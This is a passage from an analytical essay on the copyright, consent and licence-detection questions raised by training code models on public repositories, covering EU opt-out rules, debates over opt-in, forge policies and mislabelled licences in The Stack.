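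The wording of Article 3 suggests that it does not cover university researchers' code datasets. The EU protects computer programs under a separate software directive. Article 4 lists the rights in that directive among those its exception covers, but Article 3 does not. Unless national law is more generous, a university that mines source code therefore has to rely on Article 4 and respect rightsholders' reservations, as a company would. Comments and documentation are easier to fit under Article 3 than the code itself.

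Both articles allow people to make copies, but not to distribute them. A group that publishes the files as a dataset still needs permission, which it normally gets from the licence. A Munich court set another limit in November 2025, when it held that the mining exception did not cover song lyrics that a model had memorised and could reproduce. The German music rights society GEMA had brought the case against OpenAI.

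### What counts as a reservation

A developer who wants to keep code out of training under Article 4 can put a notice in several places, but none of them works well.

A standard licence file probably doesn't reserve the right to mine the code. The directive requires an express reservation, and the GPL and MIT texts, written long before it, don't mention mining. The GPL forbids any copying that it doesn't expressly permit, and one could argue that this reserves the right. But such a general statement only repeats what copyright law already provides, and if it counted, almost every work with a copyright notice would be exempt from mining. The question hardly arises with the MIT License, which already gives everyone broad permission to copy.

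A line in the README such as "Do not use this repository to train AI" is express and specific, but a court might not accept it as machine-readable. The directive's preamble mentions metadata and a website's terms and conditions as suitable means. In a dispute over a photograph from a stock-photo site, a Hamburg court suggested in 2024 that ordinary language could qualify, because software had become able to understand it. In December 2025, however, the appeal court held that the site's written terms did not meet the standard when the copying took place in 2021. Language models can now read a README easily, so a developer collecting code in 2026 has a weaker excuse for missing the notice. The notice is still easily lost, because people who copy a file into another project usually leave the README behind.

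The clearest machine-readable signal is robots.txt, a file at the top of a website that lists the pages automated visitors should leave alone. It works for a programmer who hosts a project on their own site, but on GitHub the company controls the file for the whole domain, and an individual author can't edit it. A collector who downloads repositories through Git or from an existing archive may also never check the file.

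Authors on the large forges therefore have a right to opt out but no standard way to use it. For now, it is probably sensible for authors to state their opt-out plainly in both the README and the licence file, and for collectors to search for such statements, although neither can be sure that a court would accept one as a valid opt-out.

### The AI Act's duties, and Apertus

Since August 2025, the AI Act has placed additional duties on companies that offer new general-purpose AI models in the EU. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, but not from these two duties. According to the preamble,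 the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, including in the US under fair use.

The requirement to use state-of-the-art technology strengthens the case for reading READMEs. The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific about robots.txt, which signatories agree to follow along with other widely used machine-readable signals. These duties apply to model providers and not to groups that only publish datasets, though those groups' customers may want to know which repositories carried a reservation of rights.

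The developers of Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, applied opt-outs on a large scale. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' training data, which was designed to comply with the AI Act. Most web datasets combine material from many years and check robots.txt, if at all, only when the material is collected, so they miss any later objection from an owner. The Apertus team instead collected the robots.txt files in force in January 2025 and applied them to everything gathered since 2013.

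They started with the million English and million non-English web domains that contributed the most text. They checked each domain they could still reach for current rules aimed at AI crawlers, and removed all material those rules blocked. If they found no robots.txt, they kept the data. The filter removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the non-English text, a modest loss for respecting later objections. It would presumably remove more today if more sites have blocked AI crawlers since then.

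Hernández-Cano and colleagues built their project around machine-readable opt-outs, but a filter that works by domain can't tell one GitHub repository from another. For source code, they instead used permissively licensed files, much of them from a version of The Stack from which BigCode had removed files at their developers' request.

### What follows for copyleft and unlicensed code

If training needs no permission, the GPL's duty to share source code doesn't apply to it, because that duty is a condition only for developers who rely on the permission the GPL gives. In the United States, a licence clause that forbids AI training would fail for the same reason, unless a court enforced it as a contract. In the EU such a clause could have more effect, because it might count as a reservation under Article 4.

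Copyleft matters again when people use the model. If the model reproduces a long GPL function word for word, fair use in training doesn't excuse the new copy. Henderson and colleagues warn that fair use may not cover outputs that closely resemble the training data, especially if they affect the market for that data. A programmer who ships the function in a closed product could then breach the GPL without knowing where the code came from.

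A developer who adopts this view gains far more unlicensed code than copyleft code. BigCode's licence filter, for example, removed far more code with no detectable licence than code under the GPL. Unlicensed code includes student exercises, abandoned experiments and other projects whose authors never chose a licence. People often argue about this view as though copyleft were the main issue.

Those authors' wishes are also the hardest to infer, because some wanted to keep their rights and many had probably never heard that a project needs a licence.

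### A defence is not consent

Critics object that authors haven't agreed to a use just because they can't prevent it. Fair use is only a defence, which a developer raises once an author has sued. Article 4 lets authors opt out, but it treats silence as permission, and a hobbyist who has never heard of the directive hasn't agreed by staying silent.

Defenders reply that the use of public code shouldn't depend on consent, because copyright was never meant to give authors complete control. A critic may quote a novel against the novelist's wishes, and parody would lose most of its value if the target had to approve it. In *Bartz*, Alsup called it "unthinkable" to charge people each time they remembered a book or drew on it in their own writing. Programmers have always learned by reading other people's code, including code with no licence, and nobody expects them to ask the author first.

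This is a good answer to anyone who says that using code without asking is theft, but it is less convincing at a larger scale. Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with teaching children to write because a single person with a model can produce countless competing works in a fraction of the time. The argument also doesn't address authors who have plainly refused. A US company that relies on fair use can read "do not train on this" in a README and train on the code anyway, perhaps lawfully. If the company then fills in a datasheet for the collection, it would have to report that some authors refused consent to answer the consent question honestly.

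## The view that authors should be asked first

Supporters of opt-in would want that company to leave out code from authors who refused and from everyone it hadn't asked, even if the code had a permissive licence. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, surveyed 32 people who research, build or use code models. Six had asked BigCode to take their repositories out of The Stack, and three of those six called for opt-in when asked to define ethical sourcing. One wrote that models should learn only from code that developers volunteer, "never scraped without consent, including even MIT licensed open source code".

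People defend this view with four arguments, often together in the same forum post. The arguments are worth separating because a collector could satisfy some of them without asking anyone.

### Licences chosen with programmers in mind

The first argument is that authors who chose a licence to help other programmers did not thereby agree to training. A commenter in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's Hugging Face page, accepts that the Apache licence amounts to consent as far as copyright goes. But the commenter argues that research on people usually requires informed consent, which means that participants know the likely consequences of taking part. Authors who chose a licence before language models existed could not have known those consequences. The commenter adds that authors may also have had no licence that would let them agree to some of these uses and refuse others.

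Xu and colleagues note that opt-in is the standard way to obtain consent in most of the fields they reviewed, including stem cell research and voice recording. But the comparison with research ethics is imperfect, because US rules on human research generally don't require consent for studies of records that are already public, and a public repository is more like a public record than a tissue sample.

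The argument is stronger against inferring too much from the choice of licence. A developer who preferred MIT to the GPL was mainly deciding whether other people could build closed products from the code, so the choice is weak evidence of their views on training. Many contributors didn't choose a licence at all, since anyone contributing a bug fix to an established MIT project has to accept the project's licence.

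### The work of objecting

To opt out, authors have to discover that a dataset exists, check whether it contains their code and send a request. They may have to repeat this for the next dataset. One developer in the Hugging Face discussion wrote that The Stack "Should have been opt-in in the first place", and asked how to tell everyone at once that their code was off limits. The developer wanted something like robots.txt for repositories.

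Someone replying for Hugging Face called The Stack a "great practical middle ground" and more consensual than the usual practice of scraping GitHub in secret. They asked whether it would be better if companies trained on people's repositories without offering an opt-out. The developer called this a false dichotomy, since a collector could ask permission.

BigCode's first opt-out form asked people why they wanted their code removed. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, list the reasons that kept coming up:

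- they would have preferred opt-in
- they thought it unfair to use their code without paying them
- they feared legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to their work
- they thought their code was too poor to train on
- their code contained personal data

Someone could give either of the last two reasons and still be happy about training in general. Hughes and colleagues don't say how many people gave each reason, but the numbers must have been small, because only 44 people had opted out when the team prepared the training data for its StarCoder model.

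In early 2023, the same team also held interviews and workshops with 50 people who hadn't objected, mostly from North America and Europe. Most felt neutral or positive about the use of their permissively licensed data, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out, although participants valued knowing about the use and having a choice. The team found them through the Alan Turing Institute, an open-data event and Mozilla's annual festival, which are likely to attract people who favour sharing.

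Some authors will never hear of the dataset. Opt-out treats their silence as agreement and opt-in treats it as refusal, so either default can get their wishes wrong. Supporters of opt-in can argue that wrongly leaving authors out does less harm, because an author who would have agreed loses little by being excluded, while one who would have refused loses control over their work by being included. But leaving out willing authors also disadvantages the people who build and use the models.

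### Who benefits

Another complaint is that companies profit from code written by volunteers. Drew DeVault runs SourceHut, a small forge funded by paid subscriptions. In *Changes to SourceHut's terms of service regarding LLMs*, DeVault (2026) writes that AI companies take open-source software, ignore its licences and charge for access to the resulting models. He adds that the models belong to private corporations and "give little back to the open source community". He also objects to programmers using models to rewrite software and escape its copyleft obligations, and cites as an example chardet, a Python library that detects text encodings.

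Contributors to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, have made similar complaints. In *Productivity Gain, Community Strain*, Scholtz, Griva and colleagues (2026) analysed 81 influential posts by established users to study reactions to four announcements about AI, including deals that gave Google and OpenAI access to contributors' answers. Where posts discussed compensation, 99% of the reactions were negative, and where they discussed attribution, 98% were. "We are literally curating Google's data set for free," one user wrote. Some users defaced or deleted their own answers in protest. People who comment on an unpopular announcement are not a representative sample of contributors, and answers on a website differ from code in a repository, but the anger was not confined to a few posts.

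This complaint is an incomplete argument for opt-in, because a company could pay authors without asking them, and many authors might agree to unpaid use if asked. It also fits BigCode poorly, since BigCode releases its data and models for anyone to download. DeVault himself acknowledges that models find real bugs in open-source programs, including security bugs, and that the software has become more robust as a result. Still, the complaint explains why some people who never minded a bank using their library object to a model that can write a replacement for it.

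### Conditions that collectors ignore

The remaining argument is legal. *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint posted on the Hugging Face page for The Stack's second version, relies on the rule that people who ignore a licence's conditions don't get its permission. According to the complaint, the dataset doesn't preserve the notices that most of these licences require, and leaves users to find the sources and restore the licences. The writer concludes that the dataset's makers never had permission to copy the code, and that offering an opt-out is no defence.

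Part of this view has good legal support. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that the attribution terms of an open-source licence for model railway software were conditions of the permission it granted, so someone who ignored them could be liable for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

BigCode's terms of use require anyone who downloads The Stack to follow the original licences, including their attribution clauses. Hughes and colleagues point out that the dataset records where each file came from. This helps users comply, but it is doubtful that it satisfies the publisher's own duty if the notices themselves are missing, because the MIT licence's notice requirement applies to whoever makes the copy.

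But a publisher who includes the notices has permission under the licence without asking any author. The argument supports opt-in only if nobody can meet the licence's conditions, which some people believe is the case for models.

### What Codeberg and SourceHut decided

In the summer of 2026, two forges took public positions on AI, but neither adopted opt-in.

Codeberg is a non-profit forge whose members vote on its policies. Greshake Tzovaras, Richter and Zijl (2026) report two votes that closed on 22 July in *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* ("FLOSS" stands for free/libre and open-source software). In one, members pledged that Codeberg would not use its users' code or data to train generative AI. In the other, they voted 358 to 144, with 14 abstentions, to restrict AI-written projects on the site. The amended terms prohibit projects that "mostly consist of code written by" generative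 AI tools (quoted in OMG! Ubuntu, 2026).

The pledge binds only Codeberg, and the hosting rule concerns what users may upload, so neither licenses or forbids other people to train on the code. Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues say they are happy for anyone to download a repository with Git, the standard tool for the job. They object to AI companies' crawlers, which overload the servers by requesting every page of the site, including each old version of each file.

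SourceHut followed on 27 August with new terms. From 10 September, they prohibit original content that people write with language models or that helps others use them. These rules, too, govern what the site hosts, and staff won't go looking for violations. Staff decided on the change after discussing it with users. DeVault gave several reasons, including that AI companies take code without regard for its authors' wishes, but his biggest concern was the climate. Hårek explains in *Goodbye SourceHut* why he is leaving the site over the new terms.

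SourceHut's previous terms already barred automated collection for training. In *You cannot have our user's data*, DeVault (2025) wrote that AI companies are not entitled to the data and that it is "not ours to sell". He comes closer to the opt-in view there than in the 2026 statement. But a forge that refuses on its users' behalf hasn't asked them either, and some may be glad to have their code in a training set.

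### The reply from within open source

Many people who dislike AI companies still reject opt-in because they think its supporters misunderstand what an open licence is for. In July 2026, contributors to NixOS, a version of Linux, argued about this in a forum thread called *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. A contributor who had not consented to being in the dataset asked the project to opt out. Another participant wondered why anyone with that objection would contribute to a project under a licence as broad as MIT's.

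As a young free-software advocate, the same participant had learned to imagine their worst enemy using their code in the way they would like least, and to share it only if the benefit outweighed that. They said people with strong views about how others use their work should speak up "at licensing time, not long after the fact". Someone else remembered a programmer who withdrew a Ruby library after learning that the US immigration agency ICE was using it. They understood the programmer's reaction, but thought that code is no longer open source if only approved people may use it.

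The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences, requires in its official definition of open source that a licence not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field of endeavour. A licence that excludes AI training does not meet this requirement, just as one that excludes the military would not.

The contributor who started the thread saw no contradiction in wanting other people to benefit from the code while keeping it out of a training set. They had agreed to the MIT License, and believed that the dataset and the models both violated its notice requirement. A participant who supported training under the licence terms still felt that AI companies had broken an implicit social contract that those who take from the commons also give to it. One member replied that they wanted models to train on their contributions so that the models would get better at Nix. Another doubted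 that removal would achieve much, because companies had probably used the code already.

The open-source reply seems right about licences, at least where the collector follows their terms. It is less persuasive against asking as a courtesy, because a collector who chooses to ask doesn't restrict the code. BigCode already leaves out MIT-licensed projects when their owners object, and those projects remain as open as before. The remaining disagreement is about good manners among researchers, which the text of a licence can't do much to settle.

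### What surveys show

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked whether companies should be allowed to train on public data without the copyright holder's explicit consent. Of 212 members of the public, 90% said no and 4% said yes. Among 76 AI researchers and developers, 64% said no and 31% said yes. The respondents were mostly European, and the team recruited them through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact percentages mean little. But the gap between the groups and the majority opposed among people who work on AI are both large enough to take seriously.

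The question covered all copyrighted work, including books and pictures, so the answers can't show what people think about code whose author has already given the public a broad licence.

Developers seem more relaxed about their own code. In a survey from early 2024, 554 developers who knew AI coding tools said how they would feel if their code were used as training data without their permission. The largest group, 41%, would be neither pleased nor displeased. Many wrote that they would be indifferent or even flattered if the code was open source, but unhappy if it was proprietary. The researchers had invited people who followed or contributed to AI coding projects on GitHub, which probably made the answers more favourable.

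Of the three surveys, only the one by Xu and colleagues sought out developers who had opted out of a dataset, and it reached six of them. About a fifth of its 32 respondents mentioned consent when defining ethical sourcing in their own words, while nearly half mentioned licences or copyright. More than two thirds thought that no existing code model was ethically sourced. None of the three surveys drew a random sample of the authors in a dataset, which one would want when choosing between opt-in and opt-out.

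Projects' rules about AI are a poor substitute for asking authors. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examines 281 policies of open-source projects and organisations and finds that 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions. A maintainer may ban such contributions because they take too long to review, but have no objection to training on the project's code.

### Licences that forbid training

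Authors who want to be asked can try to write that into the licence. On 30 June 2021, a day after GitHub unveiled Copilot, onatm (2021) published *License Against the Machine*, which allowed every "organic person" to copy the software as long as nobody trained AI models on it. By early 2025 the project had 15 stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) later urged developers to state whether others may train on their code, and raised the question of revising the standard licences.

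Several people have since published licence terms that restrict AI use. The programmer dumindunuwan shared *MIT Non-AI License*, a version of the MIT text that forbids training, fine-tuning or validating models without the copyright holders' written permission. This makes such uses opt-in, and the word "validating" might extend the requirement to benchmarks. SudoVanilla uses a similar text, *MIT NON-AI License*. 28pins's *NoAiLicense* is an addendum for existing licences, offered as a "good faith effort" with no guarantee that it works.

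The Fair AI Public License, listed in the ScanCode LicenseDB catalogue of licence texts, counts training a model as modifying it, so its rules for modified software apply. That definition concerns people who retrain a model released under the licence, but doesn't mention those who train a new model on somebody's code.

Banning AI training has drawbacks for authors. The Apathetic License, another addition of this kind, comes with a warning that the combined licence no longer counts as approved by the Open Source Initiative. In *Is it free software?*, a comment exchange on the Linux news site LWN (NightMonkey and NYKevin, 2026), NYKevin argued that a blanket ban violates the freedoms to study and change a program and to share changed versions, two of the four that define free software. Such a ban would stop a user from training a small model on a single project and sharing the output under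 the project's own licence.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend such licences to authors who object to training. Even where fair use overrides the clause, a collector who accepts only a fixed list of licences would leave the project out, unless the detection software misidentified the altered text as the standard MIT licence. Debian and other Linux distributions that accept only free licences would probably leave it out too, so the author would lose human users as well.

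### What opt-in would take

A collector who wanted to ask first would have to find out who can give consent for each repository, contact them, explain the planned use and record the answer. Xu and colleagues point out that training sets draw on millions of repositories, and that many owners give no contact details. They suggest a consent-management system for open-source projects, but don't design one. The simplest version might be a standard file in each repository where owners record whether they allow training, similar to the robots.txt for code that the developer on Hugging Face wanted. Under opt-in, collectors would treat a missing file as a refusal.

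An opt-in system would still have to decide whose answer counts. The NixOS contributor couldn't opt out because BigCode accepts requests only from a repository's owner, a rule it copied from GitHub. Under opt-in, the same rule would let an owner agree on behalf of contributors who object. Requiring every contributor's agreement would respect them all, but one person who couldn't be reached because they had changed their email address could keep a whole project out. Hughes and colleagues note that open licences let people copy code into other repositories, where the original owner's refusal doesn't apply. An owner's agreement could also cover files that somebody else wrote.

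Asking is much easier for a benchmark than for a training set. The documentation test by Bogomolov and colleagues draws on 43 repositories, and one person could write to all their owners in a day or two.

No large dataset of public code appears to have been built by asking authors first. In the discussion about The Stack, the person replying for Hugging Face said that an opt-in dataset would be "really great" and asked for a volunteer to lead one, but nobody in the thread came forward. One developer who had opted out of The Stack told Xu and colleagues that OLMo 2, an open language model, "doesn't use data without consent", but the researchers found that its developers had trained it on The Stack.

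## Can software tell which licence a file carries?

Collectors who don't ask authors for permission usually rely on the licence instead. A dataset like The Stack draws on far more repositories than people could check by hand, so software has to find the licences. Software can fairly easily spot a standard licence file at the top of a project, but it is much less reliable at identifying the licence of an individual file, because it usually infers this from the folder the file is in.

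Licence detection software looks for files with names such as LICENSE or COPYING, compares their text with a library of known licences, and reports the short name of each licence it recognises, such as "MIT" or "GPL-3.0-only". ScanCode, a widely used tool, has an index of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants, according to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026).

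The matching has to tolerate small differences, because people rewrap lines and leave out paragraphs. Jewitt and colleagues, for example, count a licence as present if ScanCode finds at least 90% of its text. By that test alone, an MIT licence with an added sentence forbidding AI training counts as a standard MIT licence, because all the usual text is there. A tool can tell the altered licence from the standard one only if its index includes both.

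It is hard to say how often ScanCode misreads a licence. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (2023) mentions no independent scientific benchmark that would confirm the prevailing industry assumption that ScanCode is the best tool available.

Even if software reads a licence's text correctly, it must still determine which files the licence covers. The three versions of The Stack did this in different ways.

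### Version 1 judged whole repositories

For the 2022 version, BigCode began with GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. GH Archive includes a repository's licence if the owner has set one through the website. For the remaining repositories, the team ran go-license-detector, a program that lists files that look like licences and gives a guess at the licence and a confidence score for each.

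Published figures differ on the share of repositories for which GH Archive had licence information. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* puts it at about 12%, while BigCode's paper gives 26.4 million out of 137.4 million, or 19%. The card's figure fits better with the paper's own count of 112.5 million repositories with no detected licence. If GH Archive had covered 26.4 million, the team would have had only 110.9 million left to scan.

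Jewitt and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 34% of GitHub repositories lack a LICENSE file, whereas BigCode's detector found no licence in 82% of repositories. The gap is probably so wide because BigCode took every repository it could download, including small and neglected ones.

BigCode then classed a scanned repository as permissive only if the detector's best guess for every licence-like file was a permissive licence. It therefore rejected the whole repository after a single GPL result, and it also rejected repositories with no licence.

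The rule for files was much more lenient, because BigCode kept a file if at least one repository containing it had a permissive licence. Developers copy each other's files so often that only 5.3 billion of the 51.8 billion files BigCode downloaded were distinct. The rule makes sense for an MIT library that a hundred GPL projects have copied, because the library is still under the MIT License. But it also lets in a GPL file that somebody has wrongly copied into an MIT project, as BigCode acknowledged.

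### Versions 2 and 3 judge folders

For version 2, GH Archive was much less help. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, report that it had no licence information for 97% of repositories. They used ScanCode for those, and version 3 follows the same method with newer tools. Hugging Face describes the process for version 3 in these steps:

1. Select every file whose name suggests that it contains licence information, such as LICENSE, COPYING, NOTICE, MIT.txt or README.
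2. Run ScanCode on those files and record the licences it finds.
3. Apply each licence to all files in the same folder and its subfolders. A LICENSE file at the top of a repository covers everything, while one in "src/lib" covers only that part.
4. Where a file falls under licences from several folders, combine them.
5. Label the file "permissive" if it has at least one permissive licence and no conflicting one, "non_permissive" if it has a licence that fails this test, and "no_license" if ScanCode found nothing. Files with only other legal text, such as a contributor agreement, also count as "no_license".
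6. Remove the non-permissive files.

The allowlist of permissive licences combines the Blue Oak Council's list with every licence that the detection tool, ScanCode, classifies as "Permissive" or "Public Domain". How ScanCode's makers classify a less common licence can therefore determine whether code under it enters the dataset.

The biggest change from version 1 is in the treatment of unlicensed code. Version 1 removed a repository if the software found no licence, whereas versions 2 and 3 remove a file only if the software finds an unacceptable one. Lozhkov and colleagues left out code under commercial licences because its creators did not intend it for commercial use. They left out copyleft code because they were unsure how the copyleft community felt about training and there was relatively little of it. In describing the three categories, they give no reason for adding unlicensed code.

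| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code collected up to | 2022 | 2023 | August 2025 |
| Licences assigned by | Repository | Mostly by folder | Folder |
| Code with no detected licence | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Full collection | 6.4 TB | 67.5 TB | 113.7 TB |
| Training set | About 200 billion tokens | About 550 billion tokens | About 4.9 trillion tokens |
| What users download | Code | File identifiers | Code |

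The full collection grew more than tenfold between versions 1 and 2, but only some of the growth is due to unlicensed code. Version 2 also came from a different source, the Software Heritage archive, and covered many more programming languages.

### How much of version 3 is unlicensed

Version 3's training set contains 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. The full collection lists 43.9 billion files, but 28.3 billion of these are placeholders without code, mostly for binary files, very large files and text that isn't in a recognised programming language. That leaves about 15.6 billion files with code, counting copies in different repositories separately.

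Hugging Face labels each file and gives a breakdown by licence in separate statistics files, but its two main pages on the dataset do not give the unlicensed share. Figures from the earlier versions suggest this share is large and may well be more than half. Most of the repositories BigCode downloaded for version 1 had no detected licence, so removing only the copyleft code would have left mostly unlicensed repositories.

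*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) examined 60.9 million files in version 2 that developers had copied between projects. Adding up the paper's counts shows that 62% of these files were labelled as unlicensed in version 2. This is only a rough estimate for all files in version 2, because copied files may differ from the rest. Version 3 is a new collection, so its share could be quite different.

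### Three repositories under the old and new rules

Suppose a developer publishes an application under the MIT License and includes someone else's GPL library in a subfolder, along with the library's licence file.

Under version 1's rules, the result depended on where the licence information came from. If the owner had selected MIT on GitHub's website, BigCode used that licence without running the detector, and the GPL library entered the dataset as MIT code. If BigCode ran the detector and it reported the library's licence, the whole repository failed, including the application's own MIT code. If the detector missed the subfolder, everything passed.

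Version 3 handles this case well. The top-level licence covers every file, and the GPL also covers the library's folder. This gives the library's files two conflicting licences, so version 3 leaves them out and keeps the rest of the application.

But the same rule can remove too much. An MIT library inside a GPL application inherits the GPL from the top folder, so the rule removes that copy even though anyone may reuse it under the MIT License. ScanCode also reads README files for licence information, so if the application's main README mentions that one bundled library is under the GPL, the software could apply the GPL to the entire repository.

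If a student's exercise has no licence, both versions detect this correctly and differ only in how they handle it. Version 1 rejected the repository, although an individual file could still be included if an identical copy existed in a permissively licensed repository. Version 3 accepts the exercise and labels its files "no_license".

The third repository is an MIT project into which someone has copied a single GPL file. The file begins with a comment saying that it is under the GPL, but there is no separate licence file for it. Version 1 treats the file as MIT code because the repository is under the MIT License. Version 3 does the same, because ScanCode reads only files with licence-like names and so never checks the comment in a file called "parser.c". Lozhkov and colleagues describe the method as detecting file-level licences, but most files inherit a licence from a folder.

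Running ScanCode on every file would catch the comment but take a lot of computing. Jewitt and colleagues found that full scans took too much computing for 38,518 projects, models and datasets, and version 3 covers 224 million repositories. Searching the start of each file for a few standard GPL phrases would take much less computing and catch many of these cases.

### How copying and deduplication hide a file's origin

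Only the copyright holder can offer a file on new terms, so a GPL file copied into an MIT-licensed repository is still under the GPL. Detection software nevertheless reports it as MIT, and anyone who relies on that label will treat it as MIT-licensed. If the person who copied the file also deleted its opening comment, nothing in the repository shows where it came from, and the next developer can copy it in good faith.

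Identical files can carry different licences without anyone having done something wrong. A GPL project may include MIT code as long as it keeps the notices, and a copyright holder may publish the same file under both licences. Determining which label is right requires knowing who wrote the file and where it first appeared.

Version 3 labels each copy of a file separately, so a GPL file can enter the dataset through a copy in an MIT repository, as in version 1, or through a copy in a repository with no licence. Keeping unlicensed repositories therefore lets in some of the copyleft code that the filter is meant to remove.

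Near-deduplication then makes the origin harder to trace. In version 3, the software breaks files into sequences of five tokens and groups files that have about 70% or more of these sequences in common. A group can include an original, exact copies and versions that other people have edited. For the training set, Hugging Face keeps one file from each group, choosing by these criteria in order:

1. the most stars
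2. the most forks
3. a permissive licence
4. the earliest repository creation date

The file that deduplication keeps is often not the original. If a popular application includes a copy of a little-known library, the application's copy is kept because it has more stars, and the dataset records the application's name, commit and licence. An unlicensed copy in a popular repository can also replace an MIT original, so that code anyone may reuse is labelled "no_license". The creation date would be a better clue to the origin, but it is the last criterion applied, and it dates the repository, which may be much older than the file.

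Deduplication can also remove the copy that states the licence. Two versions of a long file may be grouped as duplicates even if only one still has its GPL comment, and none of the four criteria favours keeping that version.

Version 1 had a simpler problem with exact copies. If a file appeared in several acceptable repositories, the dataset showed only the repository that came first alphabetically.

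Researchers can recover some of this information from version 3's full collection, which keeps the near-duplicates and numbers each group. But it leaves out the copies labelled non-permissive, the ones most likely to show that a file came from a GPL project.

### How often the labels are wrong

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements*, looked for copyleft code in six public training datasets. They collected GitHub repositories under the GPL or AGPL (a related strong copyleft licence), up to 10,000 for each programming language. They computed a digital fingerprint, or hash, of every file to find exact copies in the datasets. In a separate test, they searched the comment at the start of each file for the names of these licences.

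| Dataset | Files (millions) | Identical to a file in a copyleft repository | Copyleft licence in the opening comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | 28.8 | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | 115.1 | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | 18.0 | 22.8% | 4.6% |

Of these datasets, only The Stack and RedPajama were presented as permissive. Their low figures in the last column suggest that filtering by repository removes most files that openly state a copyleft licence. The Stack still contained 2.1 million such files after filtering, which is good evidence of labelling errors, although some of their comments may offer a choice of licences.

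Katzy and colleagues treat the 16.1 million exact copies they found in The Stack as a minimum, since changing a file's indentation is enough to hide a copy from their test. The figure is probably a minimum for copied files, but not for licence violations, because an MIT file that a GPL project has properly reused also counts as a match. GitHub-Code, which includes copyleft repositories on purpose, had a smaller share of exact copies than The Stack, so this measure clearly depends on more than how well a dataset filters licences.

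Katzy and colleagues also searched the opening comments for other statements about ownership or copying, and found them in 5.1 million files in The Stack. Some were plain refusals, such as notices that the code was confidential. But one search phrase, "following conditions are met", is part of the standard BSD licence, so the total must include some permissively licensed files.

Jahanshahi and Mockus used World of Code, an archive of nearly all public repositories and their histories, to look for the earliest project containing each of 583 million files from the larger training set of The Stack v2. They found that 90.3 million of the files had appeared in more than one project. For 60.9 million of these, about two thirds, the dataset listed a different project from the earliest one in the archive.

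Identifying the wrong project as a file's origin doesn't affect the licence label if both projects have the same kind of licence, as they did in 63% of these cases. The other 22.5 million files break down as follows.

| Label in The Stack v2 | Licence of the earliest known project | Files (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10.3 |
| No licence | Permissive | 9.3 |
| No licence | Restrictive | 1.9 |
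| Permissive | Restrictive | 1.0 |

About 2.9 million files therefore trace back to projects under restrictive licences. That is only 0.5% of the files checked, which a developer may consider a tolerable error rate for training data. For the copyright holders, though, each file is a separate work that someone else has published on terms the holders didn't choose.

A developer who selects only permissive files would still include the 10.3 million in the first row, although the earliest known project for each had no licence. Among the copied files with a different origin, nearly half of the permissive labels have no support from the earliest known project.

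The true figures could be higher or lower. Jahanshahi and Mockus compared exact copies, so they missed files that someone had edited. But they also assumed that a project's licence covered all its files, and they could not trace code that began outside public repositories. The dates in a project's history can also be wrong, because they come from the contributor's computer.

Jewitt and colleagues tested whether scanning only files with licence-like names finds the same licences as a full ScanCode scan. They compared the two methods on 1,089 repositories, including 380 applications on GitHub. In 49% of the applications, the shortcut found every licence that the full scan found. It found only some of them in 36% and none in 15%.

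Their list of file names is not identical to The Stack's, but the approach is the same, and the result suggests that many of The Stack's labels rest on incomplete information. If the software misses an MIT licence, the code is labelled "no_license", which is wrong but fairly harmless. Missing a GPL licence is worse, because code that should have been removed stays in the dataset. Jewitt and colleagues don't report which licences the shortcut missed, and even a full scan with ScanCode includes any mistakes the tool makes in reading licences.

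These errors can also affect the code that models generate. *CodeIPPrompt* examined whether code models would reproduce licensed programs and found violations in all the open and commercial models it tested. It attributed the violations to the large amount of restrictively licensed code in training data, some included deliberately and some because developers apply licences inconsistently.

None of these studies covers version 3. Its folder rules should avoid some of version 1's mistakes with bundled libraries, but they do nothing about copied files with no licence file of their own.

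### What it means to exclude non-permissive code

Hugging Face says that both releases of version 3 contain only files labelled "permissive" or "no_license", and that it excludes files with non-permissive licences. This describes the labels accurately. However, the unlicensed code is not free to reuse, and a reader could easily take the statement to mean that everything left in the dataset is.

The filter removes GPL code, which anyone may redistribute on certain conditions, and keeps code that carries no such permission, though the latter poses the greater copyright problem. Hugging Face tells users to follow the original licences, but they can't do this for files that have none.

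The filter also treats similar authors differently. It excludes code if the author adds a commercial licence that ScanCode recognises, but includes code if the author adds no licence, even though that author has reserved the same rights by default.

The best defence of this policy is that copyleft supporters have protested against training, whereas most people who upload code without a licence probably haven't, and they can opt out. But some do object. In *Legal issue(s)*, the developer valknight complained that version 2 included a project with no open-source licence, and asked for all distribution to stop until the project was removed.

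Hugging Face could also rely on a copyright exception, such as fair use, but that defence is weaker for anyone who publishes the files. Version 2 supplied only identifiers, so users had to fetch the code from Software Heritage. Version 3 includes the code, so Hugging Face now distributes unlicensed files directly, which seems legally riskier.

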